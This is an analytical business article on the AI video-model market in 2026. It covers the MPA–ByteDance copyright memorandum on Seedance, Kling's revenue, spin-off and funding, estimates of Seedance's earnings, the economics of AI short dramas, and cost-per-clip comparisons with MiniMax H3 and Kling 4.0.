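The MPA and ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 August. It covers Seedance and the image model Seedream in products including TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) reports that the two sides had begun talking soon after the MPA's February letter. Rivkin, who had accused ByteDance of infringement on a massive scale, praised months of "constructive engagement". ByteDance said newer versions of its models had stronger protections, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026).

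Neither side has published the specific safeguards. The Next Web argues that the agreement covers output far more than training, and points out that it isn't a licence. There is no sign that ByteDance will pay for works it may already have used, or that the studios have given up the right to sue. Neither side has announced a penalty if the filters fail.

The studios still got much of what they wanted without a trial. Disney had achieved similar results before. Character.AI changed its service after Disney sent it a letter in September 2025, and Google reportedly removed dozens of videos after receiving one in December. Promising better filters was probably much cheaper for ByteDance than fighting several studios in a country where it still has a large business.

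ByteDance has not announced a paid licence with a Hollywood studio comparable to the one Disney agreed with OpenAI for Sora in 2025. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. By the time Seedance reached CapCut, OpenAI had announced that it was closing Sora, and the Disney deal had collapsed.

Training may instead come up in a different case. In October 2026, ByteDance failed to stop a lawsuit that accuses it of scraping YouTube videos to train AI models such as MagicVideo, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). MagicVideo is a separate ByteDance video model, so the case doesn't establish anything about Seedance. But it could reveal how ByteDance collects training video, which the agreement with the MPA apparently doesn't require it to disclose.

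### Why the complaints centred on Seedance

Kling 3.0 was easier to use legally outside China than Seedance 2.0. Its top-tier subscribers abroad had access two months before CapCut brought Seedance to the United States. Official availability was probably not the main trigger for the complaints, since Kuaishou did not receive the first letters.

No major studio appears to have sued Kuaishou over Kling 3.0 or publicly threatened to, though studios may have complained privately. Axios reported that the MPA's cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance was the first it had sent to a major AI company. If that is right, and Axios counts Kuaishou as a major AI company, the MPA did not send Kuaishou one before 20 February.

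Stricter safeguards are an unlikely explanation. Kling let users build characters from videos of real people, and it completed test cases that Seedance blocked or failed, including Wallstreetcn's request for Disney-style animation. This suggests that Kuaishou relied at least partly on customers to have the necessary rights. It doesn't prove that Kling would have produced Spider-Man on request, since Wallstreetcn asked for a style, not a character.

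No Film School's *MPA Calls out Seedance 2.0 for Its Unauthorized Use of Copyrighted Works* observed that nearly all the Seedance videos people were sharing used characters or stories that belonged to someone else, so studio lawyers could collect examples from social media without testing the model. The AI filmmakers testing Kling had less need for famous characters, because they could check consistency between shots just as well with an original one.

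ByteDance's size and its ownership of TikTok also made it a more obvious target, especially for politicians. In their letter, the senators linked Seedance to long-running American complaints about Chinese piracy. Kuaishou is much less familiar in Washington. But a low profile doesn't protect a company from the studios, which sued MiniMax in September 2025 despite its much smaller reach than ByteDance's. MiniMax had advertised with famous characters, so visible copying was probably the deciding factor in both disputes. ByteDance's fame brought more attention to the second.

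Kuaishou was selling Kling to professionals, so it had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the film industry. It promoted the model at a panel during the Marché du Film, the Cannes film market, according to the press release *Global Filmmakers Are Leveraging Kling AI to Push the Boundaries of Storytelling* (openPR, 2026). Professionals need clear rights to whatever they sell, so they have a reason to avoid using other people's characters even when the software would allow it.

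## Revenue, prices and successor models through 2026

Kling's professional and overseas customers had made it a substantial business before Seedance 2.0 appeared. In 2025 it earned about 1.04 billion yuan, roughly 70 percent of it abroad, according to 钛媒体's *可灵成不了Seedance*. Caixin reported more than $20 million for December. By the summer of 2026 Kling was earning far more than that, but Seedance was probably earning several times as much as Kling.

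### Kling's income

| Period | Kling's revenue, million yuan | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 150 | 50 |
| April–June 2025 | 250 | 83 |
| July–September 2025 | 300 | 100 |
| October–December 2025 | 340 | 113 |
| January–March 2026 | over 650 | 217 |
| April–June 2026 | over 850 | 283 |
| July–September 2026 | unpublished; brokers expected about 850 | 283 |

Kling earned about 1.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025 (Kuaishou, 2026, first-quarter results; Kuaishou, 2026, second-quarter results). In March, Kuaishou hoped to double Kling's annual revenue, and if the brokers were right, it had passed that target by September.

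Kuaishou put Kling's annualised run rate for March at about $500 million, which is equivalent to about $42 million, or 285 million yuan, for the month. That is well above the first-quarter monthly average, so revenue must have climbed steeply after Kling 3.0 came out. But the monthly average for April to June was almost the same as the March figure. Kling's revenue therefore seems to have stopped growing in the spring, some months before brokers forecast a flat third quarter.

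This calculation is rough because Kuaishou rounds its figures and a run rate may treat annual subscriptions differently from revenue. But the timing fits, since ByteDance opened the Seedance 2.0 API in mid-April and 钛媒体's July article also places the main effect on Kling's professional customers in the second quarter.

Kuaishou's third-quarter announcement gave no revenue figure for Kling, as 凤凰网财经's *快手三季度由盈转亏* (2026) notes. The category that includes Kling, games and e-commerce grew only 1.5 percent year over year. DoNews cites the brokers' forecast and also reports that Kling grew nearly 90 percent over the previous quarter, but according to 第一财经, that figure is for Vanchin, a separate Kuaishou AI infrastructure service.

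Most of Kling's revenue must come from its website and API rather than its popular phone app. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that all AI image and video apps worldwide earned $150 million in the first half of 2026. Kling's total revenue for the same period was about $220 million, and its app shared the market with PixAI, Runway and others. Attracting app users has also become more expensive. Advertising agencies told 钛媒体 that winning one overseas user for an AI video app cost less than $10 in late 2025 and about $50 by July.

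### The spin-off

On 11 May, media reported that Kuaishou wanted to bring outside investors into Kling and list it separately on the stock market. Kuaishou acknowledged the reports in a *Voluntary Announcement* (2026), and on 2 July it announced a funding round of up to $3 billion.

Press reports valued Kling at $20 billion, then $18 billion, then $15 billion, but the last two figures probably describe the same deal. 钛媒体 presents them as repeated markdowns. According to Bamboo Works, new investors were to receive about 16.67 percent of the company for up to 20.45 billion yuan. That values Kling at 20.45 / 0.1667, or about 123 billion yuan ($18 billion), including the new money, and about 102 billion yuan ($15 billion) without it. The only real reduction was from $20 billion to $18 billion, and *China's Kuaishou to Spin Off Kling AI* (Lv, 2026) already gives roughly the lower figure in July.

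Kuaishou completed the funding round on 30 October, raising 19.8 billion yuan (about $2.9 billion), according to 李 (2026) in *198亿到账！AI视频最大单笔融资诞生*. 东方财富网's *29亿美元到账 快手可灵投后估值179亿美元* (2026) gives a final valuation of $17.9 billion and calls it the largest single round for a video-generation model. 徐 (2026) reports in *可灵AI198亿元融资落地* that the total fell 645 million yuan short of the maximum because two funds belonging to BlueFive, a Middle Eastern investor, paid less than they had promised. Other investors, including the software company Kingdee and the chip designer MetaX, took over some of BlueFive's share.

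Kuaishou still controls Kling through its holding company, which has 66.68 percent of the shares and 52.45 percent of the votes. Gai Kun, Kling's chief executive, owns only 3 percent but has almost 24 percent of the votes through special shares. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together own a little over 2 percent. TMTPost (钛媒体) suspects that they also invested to contain ByteDance. That is possible, but their stakes are too small to give them much influence over Kling, and Alibaba makes competing video models.

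Kling has not yet listed. In July, *China's Kling AI nears US$3 billion round at US$18 billion valuation* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Kling aimed to start the listing process in Hong Kong within a year, and DoNews now expects a filing in early 2027. The US$18 billion valuation is about 36 times annualised revenue, which is steep for a business that may have stopped growing. DoNews puts Kling's 2025 loss at about 1.9 billion yuan, nearly twice its sales. The same article reports that Li Han, who was responsible for Kling's underlying models and algorithms, left in November after less than five months in the job.

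Spending on Kling has also reduced its parent's earnings. Kuaishou lost 960 million yuan in the third quarter, after a profit of 4.5 billion a year earlier, and its shares fell 11.3 percent the next day to HK$20.42, according to Yicai's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026). Research and development spending rose by 1.5 billion yuan, which the finance chief attributed mainly to Kling, but falling advertising and livestreaming revenue reduced earnings more. According to 每日经济新闻, Kuaishou plans to invest 26 billion yuan in 2026, up from about 11 billion the year before, but it had already spent most of that by June and intends to rent more of Kling's computing power.

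At one point in May, Kling's reported valuation was more than two thirds of the market value of its parent, Kuaishou. Kuaishou's shares have fallen by more than half since late March, so Kling's new investors probably now value it at more than the stock market value of all of Kuaishou.

### How much Seedance earns

ByteDance doesn't publish Seedance's revenue, and the most widely repeated numbers come from weak sources. One investor put annualised revenue at $2 billion in a social media post. A little-known tracker puts Seedance's market share at more than 80 percent and Kling's at about 14 percent.

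Two other estimates are better, though also indirect. Several people close to Volcano Engine told 36Kr that Seedance 2.0 had earned more than 1 billion yuan in a single month. 新腕儿, a trade publication on short dramas, estimated average daily revenue of 40 million yuan for Seedance 2.0 and 7 million for Kling. 钛媒体 cites both. The Seedance figures work out to about $1.8 billion and $2.1 billion a year, so the investor's number is believable as an annual rate for the spring or early summer. It doesn't represent revenue for all of 2026, because sales were small before February and reportedly began to fall in late summer.

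Kuaishou's accounts allow a partial check on 新腕儿's figure of seven million yuan a day for Kling. That rate comes to about 640 million yuan a quarter, which is close to Kling's actual revenue for January to March but about 25% below its revenue for April to June. Based on the April to June revenue, Seedance was earning between 3.5 and slightly over 4 times as much as Kling.

The estimates of 40 million and 7 million yuan are 85 and 15 percent of their total, almost the same split as the tracker's market shares, so the tracker may have used these estimates. If so, its shares leave out every other video model. DoNews gives an even higher number, a "penetration rate" of nearly 95 percent for Seedance in short dramas, but cites no source. A penetration rate normally counts everyone who uses a product at all, and many studios use several models, so the figure is not necessarily a market share.

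The number of dramas provides another rough check. Douyin added 221,900 AI dramas and comic-style dramas in the first half of 2026, or about 37,000 a month, according to 钛媒体's *Seedance 正杀死爱奇艺们* (2026). In 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*, the founder of one production company, who uses the pseudonym Zhong Ming, says that an ordinary AI drama costs 50,000 to 80,000 yuan and that he spends at most a third of that on AI models. If studios spent a third of that amount on models for every drama, they would spend 0.6 to 1 billion yuan a month in total. Many comic-style dramas must cost much less, and some studios use other models, but Seedance also sells to advertisers and to customers abroad. A billion yuan a month is therefore high but plausible.

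### Why short dramas stopped being easy money

A live-action short drama costs 400,000 to 500,000 yuan, and Seedance 2.0 let studios make a realistic-looking AI version for about a quarter of that. Studios responded by making more dramas. One producer told TMTPost (钛媒体) that her team used to finish a drama in about a month and now takes about three weeks. China's broadcasting regulator counted nearly 550,000 new short dramas in the first ten months of 2026, more than 94 percent of them made with AI.

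Her employer reasoned that only about 2 percent of dramas become hits, so a studio that makes more dramas will have more hits. At that rate, a studio makes an average of 50 dramas for each hit. Fifty dramas cost 3.25 million yuan at 65,000 yuan each, compared with 22.5 million yuan for live action at 450,000 yuan each.

This works for the first studio to try it, but once every studio does it, many more dramas compete for about the same number of hits. If production grows sevenfold while the number of hits stays constant, studios spend as much per hit as they did with live action.

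Total time spent on ByteDance's Hongguo app rose 157 percent in a year, according to Nomura figures in 钛媒体's November article. Much of the new audience presumably came from the long-video platforms, which all lost viewing time. But the supply of dramas grew much faster than viewing, and by September producers were describing layoffs and pay cuts.

Exporting dramas helped only briefly. In April and May, Chinese studios could earn money abroad even with old domestic series by giving the characters foreign faces. By July, so many had tried it that some were receiving a dollar or less per 10,000 views. One team made five dramas for foreign viewers. Several drew 20 to 30 million views within two weeks and one passed 40 million, but together they brought in less than 200,000 yuan.

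With income this low, the price of each generated second began to matter. Half a year earlier, almost nobody had been interested in Zhong's limit of one third of the budget for models. An AI drama with realistic actors costs about 800 to 1,000 yuan per finished minute, so his limit allows around 300 yuan for models. At Seedance's original price of about 1 yuan per second, that buys about five minutes of raw footage for each finished minute.

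If two thirds of clips were satisfactory, as in ByteDance's motion test, a studio would need only a minute and a half of raw footage for each finished minute and would stay within Zhong's limit. 钛媒体 writes, without giving a source, that Seedance 2.0 raised the share of usable takes from 20 to 90 percent. The studios' worries about cost suggest that they discard much more than either figure implies. A take with good motion can still have the wrong expression, fail to match the previous shot, or run longer than the editor needs. Part of the 300 yuan also goes on pictures and other models.

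### Sora's closure, and cheaper competitors

OpenAI announced by late March that it would close Sora, the best-known American competitor, just as ByteDance was taking Seedance abroad. Kling's monthly revenue was flat from March to June, with no obvious lift from Sora's closure, although most of that revenue came from overseas. Google remained a competitor, and its Veo 3.1 was the second most used model on CrePal.ai after Seedance in the first half of the year, mainly because it was cheap.

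Shanghai-based MiniMax posed a more serious challenge with H3, which it launched on 31 July, the same day ByteDance released Seedance 2.5. H3's weights are public, so studios can run the model themselves without paying MiniMax. TMTPost (钛媒体) reports that a consumer graphics card is enough to run it.

H3 makes clips of up to 15 seconds. Users say it is less stable and harder to control than Seedance, particularly with realistic people, but these weaknesses hardly matter for much commercial work. A marketing employee at a start-up found clips of seven or eight seconds good enough for a company video, and a director working on animation and games said the results were as good as Seedance 2.0's at less than half the cost. Another director said H3 was about 70 percent as capable as Seedance in complicated narrative shots.

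A person close to ByteDance estimated that H3 took about 20 percent of customers. These were mostly small accounts in advertising and animation, so the share of revenue lost was probably smaller. The same person said that Seedance's income had started to fall, although Volcano Engine had expected it to keep growing. A single anonymous source is thin evidence for both claims, but ByteDance's discounts support them, because a seller with more demand than it can serve has little reason to cut prices.

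One drama studio spent 150,000 yuan on equipment to run H3 in-house. The same money would buy about 95 hours of Seedance footage at the reduced price of 0.44 yuan per second. The studio sometimes waited almost two hours for a finished clip, including repeated corrections. If every 15-second clip took that long and the studio made one at a time, it would need more than five years to produce 95 hours. It went back to buying Seedance for speed. The investment makes more sense for a studio that has many simple shots and can leave the machine running overnight.

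Alibaba's Wan 3.0 also puts pressure on prices. According to 钛媒体, Alibaba doesn't need Wan to be the highest-earning video model, because Wan can be one of many services that attract companies to Alibaba's cloud. MiniMax, a much smaller company, has no comparable business to support H3.

Studios increasingly mix models, using Seedance for close-ups of realistic people and difficult action, and cheaper models for simpler shots. ByteDance could therefore lose a third of a customer's shots and still keep the customer. Zhong's company chooses its production software first, then the model. Such software can break a script into shots and send each one to a model. Tencent's WorkRally, MiniMax Design and ByteDance's own Xiaoyunque compete in this market, and MiniMax Design offers Seedance, a rival's model.

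### What an acceptable clip costs

In the first half of the year, even customers with contracts worth tens of millions of yuan rarely got a direct discount on Seedance. By September, one reseller was offering up to 45 percent off Seedance 2.0 and 12 percent off version 2.5. Another quoted 钛媒体 retail prices by the second:

| Model | Price per second, yuan |
|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's list price in spring | about 1.00 |
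| Seedance 2.0, reseller, September | about 0.44 |
| Seedance 2.5 at 480p, reseller, September | about 0.60 |
| Seedance 2.5 at 720p, reseller, September | about 1.36 |
| MiniMax H3, September | about 0.10 |

The fall from 1.00 to 0.44 may overstate the cut in Seedance's price, because the September prices aren't ByteDance's official list prices and the quote for version 2.0 doesn't include a resolution.

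A model with a low price per attempt can still be expensive to use if most of its clips are unusable. The average cost of an acceptable clip is the price of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that are good enough. For Seedance 2.0, 67 percent of clips had satisfactory motion, so by that standard an acceptable ten-second clip cost about 15 yuan at the list price of 10 yuan, and about 6.50 yuan at the September price.

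Kling's price varies with the plan, the resolution and whether the clip has sound, so a break-even price is more useful than a direct comparison. In the same test, 28 percent of Kling 3.0's clips had satisfactory motion, compared with 67 percent of Seedance's. To match Seedance's cost per satisfactory clip, Kling could charge at most 42 percent as much per second, which was 0.42 yuan in the spring and 0.18 yuan in September. For users who accept any usable clip, the limit is about 85 percent of Seedance's price. The satisfaction and usability rates come from ByteDance's own benchmark, so Kling's real disadvantage may be smaller.

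This still leaves out the cost of writing the prompt and checking the result. If that work costs w per attempt, an acceptable clip costs (c + w) / p. If someone paid 50 yuan an hour spends six minutes on each attempt, w is 5 yuan. H3's success rates in the table are assumptions, starting at 70 percent of Seedance's rate, based on the director's estimate, and then going lower.

| Ten-second clip | Success rate | Generation only, yuan | With labour, yuan |
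|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 at 1.00 per second | 67% | 14.9 | 22.3 |
| Seedance 2.0 at 0.44 per second | 67% | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| H3 at 0.10 per second | 47% | 2.1 | 12.8 |
| H3 at 0.10 per second | 30% | 3.3 | 20.0 |

Counting only generation costs, H3 is far cheaper in both cases. Adding labour removes nearly all of that advantage at a success rate of 47 percent and makes H3 more expensive at 30 percent. Using Seedance for difficult shots and H3 for easy ones, as some studios do, therefore makes sense. By the stricter standard for motion, Kling 3.0 would cost more than Seedance at its September price even if Kling were free, because labour alone would come to nearly 18 yuan (5 / 0.28) per satisfactory clip.

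At 720p, a ten-second clip from Seedance 2.5 costs 13.60 yuan, about twice as much as a satisfactory clip from version 2.0. Fewer retries can't justify the higher price, because version 2.5 would be more expensive even if every attempt succeeded. Including labour narrows the gap, but a clip would still cost 18.60 yuan with version 2.5, assuming it never failed, against 14 yuan with version 2.0. The higher price therefore makes sense only for customers who want something version 2.0 can't do.

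### Seedance 2.5 and Kling 4.0

The most obvious such feature is length, now up to 30 seconds in one pass. Users can extend the result repeatedly to make a video several minutes long. One demonstration in ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) follows a singer without a cut from her dressing room, down a corridor past her dancers and onto a stage in front of a full arena. Making this shot with version 2.0 would have required joining at least two clips and hiding the seam.

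Clip length may also help explain the price, because each second of a longer clip takes more computation, even if ByteDance's sparse design reduces the effect.

The limits on reference material rose even more, from 9 images, 3 video clips and 3 audio clips at once to 30, 10 and 10. A studio could attach a whole cast, several sets and a voice for each main character. The model may not keep so many references apart, since consistency with several subjects was one of version 2.0's admitted weaknesses. It also accepts "clay renders", plain grey 3D scenes that let users fix the positions and the camera before choosing surfaces and lighting.

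Users can also edit more precisely by specifying when a change should happen in the picture or the sound, whereas version 2.0 couldn't alter the soundtrack alone. ByteDance launched the model on Jimeng's website and the paid version of Doubao, and said the overseas API would follow later.

Kuaishou caught up on video length about ten weeks later. In the second quarter it had already released Kling 3.0 Turbo, a faster, cheaper version of its previous model. In September it announced Kling 4.0 and gave selected users a version called Flash, aimed at short dramas and advertising, where speed and price matter most. The full model followed on 15 October.

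Kling 4.0 lets users set several key frames within a clip, while Kling 3.0 offered only a first and a last one. This helps with a 30-second shot, because a director can decide where a character should be after 10 and 20 seconds and leave the movement between those points to the model. Users can also correct part of a clip without regenerating all of it, which addresses one of the main annoyances of Kling 3.0 at launch. The output reaches 4K with high dynamic range, meaning a wider span between the darkest and brightest tones, which cinemas and newer televisions can show.

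These choices continue Kuaishou's effort to win over professionals. On November's results call, chief executive Cheng Yixiao mentioned an animated feature made partly with Kling in 4K and a presentation at the Toronto film festival's new market (ITBear, *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿*, 2026). Film companies may pay more per second than drama studios do, but they are a much smaller group and buy far fewer seconds.

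Evidence on quality is still limited. Kling 4.0 leads Seedance 2.0 on Arena and in *ClayBench*, but both comparisons are between a new model and one from February. Studios and resellers told 钛媒体 in September that Seedance was still the best for realistic people, complicated movement and stability, but that was a month before Kling 4.0 came out.

Cheng said that Kling's takings rose after the launch of Kling 4.0, and that both the number of paying users and their average spending are growing, according to 罗 (2026), in *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升*. Takings are what customers pay in a given period, so they include annual subscriptions that Kuaishou will count as revenue only gradually. A popular launch can therefore raise takings quickly without changing the long-term trend. The fourth-quarter results will be the first to include the full model, and Kuaishou has warned that the group's revenue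 and profit for that quarter may remain under pressure.
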